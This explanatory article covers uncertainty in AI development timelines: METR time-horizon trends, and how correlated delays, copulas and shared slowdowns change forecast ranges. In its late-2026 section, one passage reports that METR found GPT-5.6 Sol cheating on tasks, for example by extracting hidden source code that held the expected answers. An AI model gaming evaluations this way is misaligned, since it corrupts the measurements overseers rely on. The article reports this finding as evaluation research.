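# Uncertainty in AI development timelines and the effect of correlated delays

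## What a timeline forecast estimates and what makes it uncertain

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a defined level of capability or use. Policymakers, AI companies and safety researchers consult these forecasts when deciding how soon to prepare for systems that could do much of the work people now do. Because the date is uncertain, a careful forecaster spreads probability over many dates, and the width of that spread can matter as much to planning as its middle. Forecasters often build the spread by splitting the path into steps, estimating how long each will take and adding up the estimates. The width then depends heavily on whether the steps run late for separate reasons or for the same ones.

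A milestone is a defined capability or level of use whose date someone wants to forecast. A simplified path has four milestones. The first is a research milestone, such as a training method that lets AI systems learn from projects lasting weeks. The second is automated coding, when AI does all the programming at a leading AI company. The third is automated research, when AI also chooses and runs the experiments. The fourth is wide deployment, when organisations across the economy use such systems for ordinary work. A stage is the work that leads from one milestone to the next, and its duration is the time that work takes.

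The date a forecaster gives depends heavily on which milestone they have in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, separates technical capability from operational deployment and from the transformation of society. It cites an expert survey with median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some disagreement would remain even if forecasters used the same definitions. The review notes that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

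### Dates as a probability distribution

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible date. Suppose a forecaster gives automated coding a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2029 and 90% by the end of 2035. The median, with half the probability on either side, is the end of 2029. The 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile, the end of 2027, to the 90th percentile, the end of 2035. The forecaster therefore gives a 20% chance that the true date falls outside it.

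That interval reaches two years before the median and six years after it. This asymmetry is normal, because a stage cannot take less than zero time but can overrun almost without limit. Forecasters often describe durations with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. A duration is then as likely to be less than half the median as more than twice the median, and the same holds for any other factor. For example, if a stage has a lognormal duration with a median of two years and a 10% chance of finishing within one year, it also has a 10% chance of lasting more than four. Its average duration is about 2.3 years, because the long overruns raise the average.

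Forecasters usually combine several stages with Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random duration for each stage, adds the durations to get an arrival date, and repeats the process. After 10,000 rounds, the 1,000th and 9,000th earliest dates are the ends of the 80% interval.

The draws need a rule for how the stages relate, which is usually measured by correlation. Correlation is a number from -1 to 1 that describes how far two quantities tend to be high or low together. For example, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that different AI models' success rates across a set of software tasks had an average correlation of about 0.73, so tasks that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the others.

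### Uncertainty in one stage and uncertainty that stages share

Some uncertainty affects only one stage. For example, whether banks and hospitals take two years or five to approve AI systems for ordinary work affects the date of wide deployment but not the date of automated coding. When a forecaster adds up several stages, these surprises partly cancel because some stages run long while others run short. Shared surprises lengthen or shorten all the affected stages together. For four stages, each with the lognormal duration described above, the 80% interval for the total is about six to thirteen years if the stages are independent and four to sixteen if they are perfectly correlated.

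A common shock, meaning a single event that delays several stages or several developers, can make durations correlated. A war that cut off the supply of advanced chips would interrupt work on automated coding at every company at once, and if it lasted, it would also delay automated research and deployment. A rare shock like this is absent from most simulated futures, so it moves the median forecast little and mainly adds probability to late dates.

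A shared input is a resource that affects the speed of several stages, such as research labour or compute (the computing power used to train AI models, run experiments and operate AI systems). A shortage can delay several stages without any single dramatic event. If data centres take longer to build than expected, researchers can run fewer experiments and, later, companies can run fewer copies of the finished system. Competition for a shared input can also slow one stage as another speeds up. Compute that a company uses to serve customers is unavailable to its researchers, so faster deployment of today's models can slow research on the next ones.

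The third source is a shared unknown rate, meaning a pace or difficulty that is common to all the stages and becomes clearer as the early ones progress. For example, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If the stages up to automated research would take six years at the old pace, they would take three years at double the pace, about four and a half at 1.3 times, and two at three times.

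Earlier stages provide evidence about which multiple is right. If the research milestone arrives in one year when the old pace implied two, the estimates for automated coding and automated research should also be shorter. A simulation that draws each stage's pace independently leaves out this update. It is unclear how far METR's number applies to later stages. Infobae reports that the underlying index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

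### Conditional and all-things-considered forecasts

A conditional forecast depends on an assumption, such as no government slowing development. An all-things-considered forecast is a forecaster's final view after adjusting a model for what it leaves out. Readers often compare the two as if they estimated the same thing.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a serious government slowdown at 30%. She gives automated research a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. Her conditional forecast, assuming no slowdown, is 60%. Her all-things-considered forecast is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. The median date falls before the end of 2030 in the conditional forecast and after it in the all-things-considered one, although both rest on the same beliefs. A newspaper that attributed the two numbers to different people would wrongly suggest that they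 disagreed.

A forecast that assumes no slowdown tends to have a narrower interval as well as an earlier median, because it excludes an event that would delay several stages together. The narrower interval results from that assumption and is not a sign of greater confidence. Conditional forecasts are still worth making. Sarma and colleagues recommend them to governments, arguing that officials can learn little from a bare 20% chance of some event about whether a given policy would change that chance.

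### METR's time horizon

Many timeline models extrapolate a measured trend, often in METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that we can learn almost nothing from it about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects that its tasks are contrived and its sample of human testers is small and unrepresentative. He also quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, which called the time horizon the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

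For the original measurement, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, the shortest taking a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of them, ran each AI model about eight times per task, and fitted a curve for the probability of success:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon was four to six times shorter. Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for its o3. It doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days).

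A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the AI works unattended. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed, according to METR's page for new results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The human times come from people new to the project. On a sample of METR's own code fixes, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained the code.

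Errors in the measure are correlated across models, much as delays are correlated across a chain of stages. Tasks that take humans equally long vary widely in how hard they are for AI, so a batch that happens to be easy raises the estimated horizon of every model. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope of the trend more than any single reading. But when a forecaster dates several milestones by the horizon each requires, an error in the level of the trend moves all those dates together.

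The same paper gives a clear example of a conditional forecast. It perturbed its data 10,000 times and recorded when the trend would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The 80% interval was about two years wide and centred on mid-2029. This interval left out future changes in the trend and doubt about whether the tasks resemble real work, and the paper attributes most of its uncertainty to those two factors.

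Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes how she adjusted a trend to make a personal forecast. In January 2026 the long-run trend implied a top horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that progress had sped up, so she set her median at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. These percentiles lie at nearly equal ratios from the median (1.6 below, 1.7 above), which is consistent with a lognormal distribution. By early March, after one new model, she considered the forecast much too conservative.

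### The time horizon in late 2026

The model that changed Cotra's mind was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) compares METR's estimate of 12 hours for this model with 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. Lee also notes that the confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and METR cannot set a firm upper limit without enough tasks that a model fails. The upper limit was already unreliable for the previous Claude, Opus 4.5, on the older version of the suite. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, from The Decoder, reports an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper limit above 20 hours that METR attributed to noise. The firm estimates therefore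 go up to only a few hours, for models from 2025.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, at roughly 16 hours according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. At the same time, METR posted a notice on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR (2026) began to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June but found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's detected rate of cheating was at least as high as that of any public model METR had tested with the same basic software.

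METR's newest work is an update dated 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review.

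Estimates of the doubling time also vary. Newsroom America gives four months as the figure from METR's original plot, but the 2025 paper reported about seven. The paper also reported 143 days for models from 2024 alone, and about 70 days on a separate set of coding problems, where flawed time estimates probably exaggerated the speed. The figures Lee lists for o1 and Opus 4.6 imply a doubling every three and a half months, but the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 allows anything from two months to nearly five. A time horizon of 16 hours in spring 2026 would reach one working month around the middle of 2027 if it doubled every four months, and in spring 2028 if it doubled every seven.

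Even if time horizons double steadily, progress may not be steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Difficulty rises again for longer tasks, so going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is a much bigger step than going from 3 minutes to 30, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

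The sharpest dispute is over AI's time horizon on real work. The November 2026 essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to estimate the 80% horizon on actual research tasks at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Extrapolations of METR's trend are 33 and 41 times higher. Part of that gap probably comes from measuring task length differently, since company researchers know their own code and METR's human testers did not. Dividing the OpenAI gap by METR's factor of 5 to 18 for this difference still leaves a large discrepancy of roughly two to seven times.

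The essay also argues that real-world horizons grow far more slowly than forecast, but the evidence for this is less one-sided. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 23% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026 and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. The higher success rate on tasks twice as long suggests that the horizon at these modest success rates doubled in under seven months. The essay's claim is based on the 80% success level between June and October, where growth may well have been slower.

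The kind of task may matter more than its length for getting from automated coding to automated research. METR's November update included work that requires judgement, and in one exercise models had to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful.

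## How correlation changes the total of several stages

Suppose a path to automated research has five stages, each with an expected duration of two years and a standard deviation of one year. The standard deviation measures how far a duration typically falls from its mean. It is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The expected total is ten years whatever the correlation between stages, because the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means, but the spread of the total depends on the correlation.

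To calculate it, let n be the number of stages, s the standard deviation of each and r the correlation between any two. The total's distance from its mean is the sum of the stages' distances from theirs. Squaring that sum produces n squared terms, one for each stage, and n(n − 1) products that pair one stage with another. Each squared term averages s². Each product averages r s², by the definition of correlation. The variance of the total is therefore

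n s² + n(n − 1) r s² = n s² [1 + (n − 1) r]

Cost estimators use the same result for project budgets. *One Number to Correlate Them All* (2023) covers the general case, in which each part of a project has its own variance. The table applies the formula to the five stages, assuming the total follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The 0.7 row uses the correlation from the AI 2027 forecast.

| Correlation between stages | Standard deviation of the total | 80% interval | Chance of finishing within 6 years |
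|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 years | 7.1 to 12.9 years | 4% |
| 0.2 | 3.00 years | 6.2 to 13.8 years | 9% |
| 0.7 | 4.36 years | 4.4 to 15.6 years | 18% |
| 1 | 5.00 years | 3.6 to 16.4 years | 21% |

A forecaster who wrongly assumes the stages are independent will understate the chances of both early arrival and a long delay. At a correlation of 0.7, finishing within six years is more than four times as likely as with independent stages. According to GAO's *Correlation between Cost Elements*, guidance from the audit office of the US Congress, correlation matters at the 80th percentile but much less near the 50th.

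Negative correlation between stages, which can arise when deployment and research compete for compute, narrows the spread of the total. This effect is limited because variance cannot be negative. If five stages have the same correlation r between every pair, r cannot fall below −0.25, since five stages cannot all move in opposite directions at once.

### Splitting a path into more stages

Forecasters often split a long timeline into stages because the stages are easier to think about. If they then treat the stages as independent, the forecast range for the total becomes narrower even though they have learned nothing new.

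Take a ten-year path with a standard deviation of five years, or 50% of its mean. Now divide it into n equal stages and keep the 50% for each. The standard deviation of the total becomes

5 √[r + (1 − r)/n] years

| Number of stages | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 years | 5.00 years | 5.00 years |
| 5 | 2.24 years | 3.00 years | 4.36 years |
| 20 | 1.12 years | 2.45 years | 4.23 years |
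| 100 | 0.50 years | 2.28 years | 4.19 years |

With 100 independent stages, the 80% interval runs from 9.4 to 10.6 years. Nobody could forecast a decade of research that precisely, and the precision comes entirely from assuming independence. With any positive correlation r, splitting the work into more stages soon stops narrowing the interval, because the standard deviation cannot fall below 5√r years. Even a modest correlation matters when there are many stages. If the true correlation is 0.2 and there are 100 stages, assuming independence understates the standard deviation by almost four fifths.

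A forecaster can check for this problem by estimating the whole path directly and comparing the spread of that estimate with the spread of the summed stages. Twenty independent half-year stages would each need a standard deviation of 1.1 years to reproduce the original five-year figure. A forecaster who finds that implausibly large for a half-year stage should either model the stages as correlated or explain why the direct estimate was too wide.

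### Why the median can move earlier

The median total does not generally equal the sum of the stages' medians. In the normal example, the median total is ten years at any correlation because a normal distribution is symmetric. Lognormal durations have long overruns, and their median total is usually longer than the sum of the stages' medians.

The proof is short. Write each duration as mᵢ e^(xᵢ), where mᵢ is the stage's median and xᵢ is a normal variable with mean zero. Let M be the sum of the medians and wᵢ = mᵢ/M each stage's share of it. Suppose a Gaussian copula, which a later part of this section explains, links the durations. Any weighted sum of the xᵢ is then also normal. The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means states that a weighted average of positive numbers is at least as large as their weighted geometric mean, so

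total = M Σ wᵢ e^(xᵢ) ≥ M e^(Σ wᵢ xᵢ)

The exponent on the right is normal with mean zero, so it is zero or more at least half the time. The total is then M or more at least half the time, so its median is at least M. If the stages are perfectly correlated, they all reach their medians in the same simulated future, so the median total is exactly M.

Correlation can therefore shorten the median total time. This table is for five stages with lognormal durations, each with a median of two years and a 10% chance of finishing within one. The correlation is between the underlying normal variables, and all figures are approximate.

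| Correlation | Mean total | Median total | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.6 years | 11.2 years | 8 to 16 years |
| 0.7 | 11.6 years | 10.4 years | 6 to 19 years |
| 1 | 11.6 years | 10.0 years | 5 to 20 years |

When the stages are independent, most simulated futures include at least one long overrun, and the time saved in shorter stages is not enough to offset it. Correlation concentrates the overruns in fewer futures, where several stages run late together. The remaining futures finish earlier, and the mean total stays the same.

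In its guidance on schedules, GAO simulated building a house, first with independent activities and then with a correlation of 0.9 between activities in related trades. The median completion date moved one day earlier, from 25 to 24 February, and the 80th percentile moved from 4 to 9 March.

The same problem affects other percentiles. Imamura and Kato (2025) proved that unless the parts are perfectly dependent, the total's percentile exceeds the sum of the parts' percentiles at one or more levels. At those levels, adding up the stages' percentiles gives too early a date. For lognormal stages with a Gaussian copula, the median is one of them.

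These comparisons change the correlation but keep each stage's distribution fixed. A forecaster who adds a new cause of delay, such as a possible war, also increases the expected length of the stages. That can move the median of the total later even though it increases correlation.

### Stages that run in parallel

Some stages can run at the same time. Suppose automated research requires both a new data centre and a new training method, and separate teams start work on them today. The milestone's date then depends on whichever finishes later. *Exact Distribution of the Max/Min of Two Gaussian Random Variables* (Nadarajah and Kotz, 2008) explains that the same calculation applies in computer chip design, where delays along one path add up and the later signal determines the timing where two paths meet.

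For two normal durations with the same mean m, standard deviation s and correlation r, the expected later finish is

m + s √[(1 − r)/π]

The formula holds because the later of two times equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average has mean m. The difference between the two times is normal with mean zero and standard deviation s√[2(1 − r)], and the average size of such a variable is its standard deviation times √(2/π). Half of that is the second term. Burauskaitė and Aksomaitis (2003), in *Moments of extremes of normally distributed values*, prove the formula for durations with different standard deviations too.

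If each team's duration has a mean of two years and a standard deviation of one, the expected wait until both teams finish is 2.56 years when the durations are independent, 2.31 at a correlation of 0.7 and 2.00 at perfect correlation. Correlation shortens the wait because one team is less likely to finish on time while the other is late. But it also widens the range of outcomes. By Burauskaitė and Aksomaitis's variance formula, the standard deviation of the wait rises from 0.83 years when the durations are independent to 0.95 at a correlation of 0.7.

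Correlation has a larger effect when more stages run in parallel. Burauskaitė and Aksomaitis show that the extra wait for three equal stages is one and a half times as long as for two. The expected finish is then 2.85 years if the stages are independent and 2.46 years at a correlation of 0.7. Their simulations with four and a hundred variables show an even steeper dependence on correlation.

Correlation matters less when one stage is clearly the bottleneck. If the data centre has a mean of three years and the training method a mean of two, each with a standard deviation of one year, Nadarajah and Kotz's formula gives an expected finish of 3.20 years under independence and 3.04 at a correlation of 0.7. The training method rarely finishes last in either case.

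Sometimes one success is enough, as when two companies race to automate coding. The expected time until the first one finishes is m − s √[(1 − r)/π]. With the same two-year mean and one-year standard deviation, that is 1.44 years if the companies' finish times are independent and 1.69 years if their correlation is 0.7. A second company brings the first success forward mainly when it might succeed while the other is stuck, which is less likely if both face the same obstacles.

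### Correlated dates and correlated durations

Dates can be strongly correlated even when durations are independent. In a sequence of five stages, any delay in the first two also delays the end of the fifth. Let D₂ be the date on which stage 2 ends and D₅ the date on which stage 5 ends, measured from today. With independent stages of equal variance s², the variance of D₂ is 2s² and the variance of D₅ is 5s². Their covariance, the average product of their distances from their means, is 2s², because they have only the first two durations in common. The correlation is

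2s² / √(2s² × 5s²) = √(2/5) ≈ 0.63

The difference between correlated dates and correlated durations matters when a forecaster asks experts for dates. Suppose their answers imply a correlation of 0.63 between the second and fifth dates. Independent durations would produce the same correlation, so it is not evidence of a shared cause. A forecaster who mistakenly used 0.63 as the correlation between durations would raise the standard deviation of the five-stage total from 2.24 to about 4.2 years. When the durations do have a correlation of 0.7, the correlation between the two dates is about 0.95.

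A more informative question is how an early delay should change the estimates for the remaining stages. Suppose stage 2 ends one year late. If the stage durations are independent, the expected end of stage 5 also moves back by one year. If they have a correlation of 0.7 and a joint normal distribution, it moves back by about 2.2 years, which includes the year already lost and about five months for each of the three remaining stages. An expert who would leave the later durations unchanged is treating the durations as independent, even if the stages' end dates move closely together.

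### Drawing correlated durations with a Gaussian copula

In a Monte Carlo simulation, a copula lets the forecaster draw correlated durations while keeping the distribution chosen for each stage. Ruppert (2011), in *Copulas*, describes a copula as a distribution for the variables' percentiles, which contains all the information about their dependence and none about their individual distributions. The Gaussian copula, also called the normal copula, uses the pattern of dependence found in correlated normal variables.

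Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, set out a procedure that works for any number of stages:

1. Choose a distribution for each stage's duration.
2. Estimate a rank correlation for each pair of stages. This measures whether the longer values of one tend to accompany the longer values of the other, using only their order. Convert each rank correlation ρ to a normal correlation with r = 2 sin(πρ/6), so that 0.70 becomes about 0.72.
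3. Draw one normal number for each stage, with those correlations between the numbers.
4. Convert each number to its percentile on the standard bell curve.
5. Find the duration at that percentile of the stage's own distribution.
6. Add the durations, record the total and repeat.

When every pair of stages has the same correlation r, an easy way to do the third step is to draw one common number G and a separate number eᵢ for each stage, all from the standard bell curve, and calculate √r G + √(1 − r) eᵢ. Suppose r is 0.7, G is 1.0 and the separate numbers for two stages are 0.5 and −0.8. The combined numbers are 1.11 and 0.40, which lie at the 87th and 65th percentiles. If both stages have the lognormal distribution with a median of two years, their simulated durations are about 3.6 and 2.5 years. Both are longer than the median, the second only because the common number outweighed its negative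 separate number.

The procedure uses rank correlation because ordinary correlation depends on the shapes of the distributions. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (1999), in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, warn that people often assume rules for normal and similar variables also hold for skewed ones. For example, if two perfectly dependent durations are lognormal, and their logarithms have standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, their rank correlation is 1 but their ordinary correlation is only 0.44. The variance formula at the start of this section uses ordinary correlation, so a forecaster cannot always insert a copula's correlation setting into it directly. The difference is small for the moderately skewed stages used here, where a copula correlation of 0.7 gives an ordinary correlation of 0.67.

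Experts still have to supply the correlations. One method Clemen and Reilly describe is to tell an expert the value of one quantity and ask what percentile they expect for the other. If stage 1's duration is at its 90th percentile and the expert expects stage 2's to be at its 78th, the implied rank correlation is (78 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 0.7.

These judgements are imprecise. Clemen and Reilly asked 58 business students to estimate correlations between three pairs of financial variables, such as the monthly returns of two stock indices. The average error was about 0.25 with each of three methods, and the students tended to underestimate the two highest correlations. We should be careful about applying this to AI timelines, where experts cannot draw on decades of monthly data. But an error of that size has a limited effect in the five-stage example. If the true correlation is 0.7, a guess of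 0.45 gives a standard deviation of 3.7 years instead of 4.4, while assuming independence gives 2.2.

Clemen and Reilly reached a similar view after testing a model of a small airline deciding whether to buy an aircraft. They changed the model's correlations by 0.25 in various combinations, and in half of the cases the standard deviation of profit stayed within 13% of the original. Leaving correlation out of this model made the forecast too wide, with a standard deviation of about $23,600 instead of $20,200. Some of the correlations were negative, as higher ticket prices, for instance, tended to accompany fewer hours flown.

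### Why the Gaussian copula understates joint extremes

How often several stages run extremely late together depends on the choice of copula, even when every stage's distribution and every correlation are fixed. Haas (1999), in *On Modeling Correlated Random Variables in Risk Assessment*, found that the method of generating correlated inputs can substantially change a simulation's results.

Ruppert measures joint extremes with the coefficient of upper tail dependence. With a Gaussian copula and a correlation of 0.7, if stage 1 takes longer than its 90th percentile, there is a 47% chance that stage 2 also exceeds its 90th percentile. This chance falls to 27% at the 99th percentile and 16% at the 99.9th. The coefficient is the limit of this chance as the percentile approaches 100. For a Gaussian copula it is zero at any correlation below 1, so the most extreme overruns behave almost as if the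 stages were independent.

Asmussen and Rojas-Nandayapa proved in *Asymptotics of sums of lognormal random variables with Gaussian copula* (2008) that, even when lognormal stages are correlated, the chance of an extremely long total eventually becomes the same as for independent stages. Tankov points out in *Asymptotics of log-normal random variables* (2013) that a single very long component is enough to make the whole sum very long. Far into the tail, such overruns by a single lognormal stage are more common than overruns by several stages together.

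An extremely short total is different, because every stage must be short. Gulisashvili and Tankov (2013), in *Tail behavior of sums and differences of log-normal random variables*, showed that correlation continues to matter there. For n equal stages, the main term in the chance that the total is less than a very small x is

exp(−(log x)² / 2v), with v = σ² [1 + (n − 1) r]/n

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of each duration. The bracket is the same as in the formula for the variance of a total. For extremely long totals, v is σ², whatever the correlation.

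These results describe limits, and Gulisashvili and Tankov report that their approximations converge slowly. At the horizons that matter for planning, correlation makes both very short and very long totals more likely. With the five lognormal stages from earlier, the chance of taking more than 20 years rises from just over 1% under independence to about 8% at a correlation of 0.7. The chance of finishing within five years rises from less than 0.1% to about 6%.

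A forecaster who expects extreme delays to coincide more often can use a t copula. Demarta and McNeil (2005), in *The t Copula and Related Copulas*, start from the fact that a t distribution is a mixture of normal distributions with different spreads. In practice, the simulation draws correlated normal numbers as before and then multiplies all of them by one random factor. When that factor is large, every stage is likely to land far from its median at once. With ν degrees of freedom, the coefficient of tail dependence is

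2F(−√[(ν + 1)(1 − r)/(1 + r)])

where F is the cumulative distribution of a t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. For a correlation of 0.7 and ν = 4, the coefficient is 0.39, compared with zero for the Gaussian copula. As ν increases, the t copula approaches the Gaussian one and the difference disappears.

The t copula is symmetric, so it makes extremely short durations coincide more often as well as extremely long ones. That may be reasonable if the stages share an unknown difficulty that could be very low or very high. A Gumbel copula links extremely long durations more strongly than extremely short ones, so it suits causes such as a war or a ban, which can stop work at every stage but cannot speed it up.

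## How shared causes produce correlated delays

A forecaster can include the cause of correlated delays in the simulation, whereas a copula makes stages run late together without representing the cause. If she thinks a long chip shortage might slow AI research, she estimates the chance of a shortage and how much longer each stage would take during one. These two estimates then determine the correlation between the stages and any change in the expected total time.

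### A slowdown that affects every stage

The five independent stages from before each have a mean duration of two years and a standard deviation of one year. Each round of the simulation now draws five durations, with a 20% chance that a lasting slowdown doubles all of them. The mean total rises from 10 years to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 years.

To find the correlation, let M be the multiplier, which is 1 with probability 0.8 and 2 with probability 0.2. Its mean is 1.2 and the mean of its square is 1.6. Without a slowdown, a stage's duration has a mean of 2 and its square has a mean of 5 (the squared mean plus the variance). Once M is included, a stage has a mean of 2.4 years, and

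covariance of two stages = 1.6 × 2 × 2 − 2.4² = 0.64

variance of one stage = 1.6 × 5 − 2.4² = 2.24

correlation = 0.64 / 2.24 ≈ 0.29

A forecaster who entered 0.29 by hand without changing any stage's mean or standard deviation would get a very different forecast. The table's figures are based on a normal distribution for the total, except that the last row uses two normal distributions, one for the case with the slowdown and one for the case without it.

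| Model | Mean | Median | 80% interval | Within 6 years | Over 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent stages | 10 years | 10.0 years | 7.1 to 12.9 years | 4% | under 0.1% |
| Correlation of 0.29 set by hand | 10 years | 10.0 years | 5.8 to 14.2 years | 11% | 1% |
| 20% chance of a slowdown | 12 years | 10.7 years | 7.4 to 20.0 years | 3% | 13% |

A slowdown cannot speed anything up, so modelling it directly makes finishing within six years slightly less likely. Setting the correlation by hand instead nearly triples that chance. Even if each stage's mean is corrected to 2.4 years and its standard deviation to 1.5, a normal distribution for the total gives an 80% interval of 5.7 to 18.3 years, which is too early at both ends.

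The median moves by only about eight months, but the 90th percentile moves by seven years. The 90th percentile is also sensitive to the assumed chance of a slowdown, and would be 14.9 years if that chance were 10% instead of 20%.

The correlation is also a poor guide to how severe the slowdown is. It is only 0.29 because the length of each stage also varies a lot for reasons unrelated to the slowdown. If every stage took exactly two years without the slowdown, the same slowdown would produce a correlation of 1.

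### Assigning causes to stages

Project engineers have long used this approach. *Statistical dependence in risk analysis for project networks using Monte Carlo methods* (Van Dorp and Duffey, 1999) gives the example of four painters who each paint one outside wall of a house. The weather affects all four painters, so the times they take are correlated. Someone who knew the weather in advance could reasonably treat those times as independent. In the slowdown example, M corresponds to the weather.

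One advantage is that the forecaster has fewer numbers to estimate. Van Dorp and Duffey point out that a correlation matrix for 100 activities has 10,000 entries. Leaving out duplicates and each activity's correlation with itself, 4,950 remain. Experts find these coefficients hard to interpret, and may choose values that cannot all hold at once. For example, if stage 2 has a correlation of 0.9 with both stage 1 and stage 3, the correlation between stages 1 and 3 must be at least 0.62, but an expert who sees no direct link between those two stages might enter zero. Van Dorp and Duffey report that matrices estimated by hand are generally inconsistent in this way, so analysts have to alter them before they can run the simulation.

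GAO gives the same reason for what it calls the risk driver method, in which an analyst assigns one risk to several activities. If the risk occurs in a simulated future, it occurs in all those activities. In *Relating risks*, Schuyler (2000) rates detailed modelling of the system as a better way to represent correlation than correlation coefficients, but he advises matching the effort to how much the variables matter for the decision.

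A shared cause may affect only part of the path. *Global and Local Risk Factors Causing Correlation between Activities* separates factors that affect every activity in a schedule from those that affect only some. Suppose the 20% chance of doubling applies only to the last three of the five stages, perhaps because the first two need few chips. The total then has a mean of 11.2 years and a standard deviation of 3.5 years, compared with a standard deviation of 4.9 years when the slowdown affects all five stages.

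The main weakness of the method is that it includes only the causes someone has thought of. Van Dorp and Duffey suggest finding them in brainstorming sessions with a project's engineers, who usually have experience of similar projects. AI forecasters have much less relevant experience. One reasonable compromise is to model the largest known risks explicitly and use a modest copula correlation for the rest, taking care not to count the same risk twice.

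### One-off pauses and lasting slowdowns

A pause delays every later milestone, but work then resumes at its old pace. A lasting slowdown also delays every later milestone, because each remaining stage takes longer.

Suppose each of the five stages would take exactly two years, and something goes wrong at the end of year 3, halfway through stage 2. In one case, all work stops for six months. In the other, all remaining work takes 25% longer.

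| Milestone | Planned date | After a six-month pause | After a 25% slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of stage 2 | Year 4 | Year 4.5 | Year 4.25 |
| End of stage 3 | Year 6 | Year 6.5 | Year 6.75 |
| End of stage 4 | Year 8 | Year 8.5 | Year 9.25 |
| End of stage 5 | Year 10 | Year 10.5 | Year 11.75 |

At the first milestone after either one begins, the slowdown looks less serious than the pause, but by the end of stage 5 it has caused three and a half times as much delay. The total delay from a slowdown depends on how much work remains when it begins, so a slowdown causes the most delay when it comes early.

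The doubling also widens the forecast much more than the pause does. With the original uncertain durations, a 20% chance of a one-year pause raises the standard deviation of the total from 2.24 to 2.27 years, while the 20% chance of a doubling raises it to 4.9 years.

A pause creates almost no correlation between the durations of successive stages, even though it delays every later date. If a six-month pause is certain but equally likely to fall in any of the five stages, the correlation between their durations is about −0.01, slightly negative because a pause that falls in one stage does not fall in another. However, a pause can correlate delays in work that happens at the same time, as when a government order stops two AI companies for six months.

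A short delay can have a lasting effect if it recurs. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a mathematical model in which better AI speeds up the research that improves it. If this feedback is strong enough, capability becomes infinite at a finite date, which is a sign that the model has broken down rather than a prediction. Adding any fixed delay, however short, between making an improvement and using it in research prevents this. Other steps keep getting faster but the delay does not, so it eventually limits the pace, though growth is still extremely fast.

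### An unknown pace shared by all stages

A shared unknown rate can correlate stages even if no event disrupts them. A standard model gives each stage an exponential duration, so an unfinished stage has the same chance of finishing in the next month however long it has already lasted. If a stage finishes at a rate of λ per year, its mean duration is 1/λ years. The forecaster does not know λ, so she gives it a probability distribution. The gamma distribution, which covers positive numbers and has a shape and a rate parameter, is a convenient choice. With a shape of 3 and a rate parameter of 4, the mean duration of a stage is 4/(3 − 1), or 2 years.

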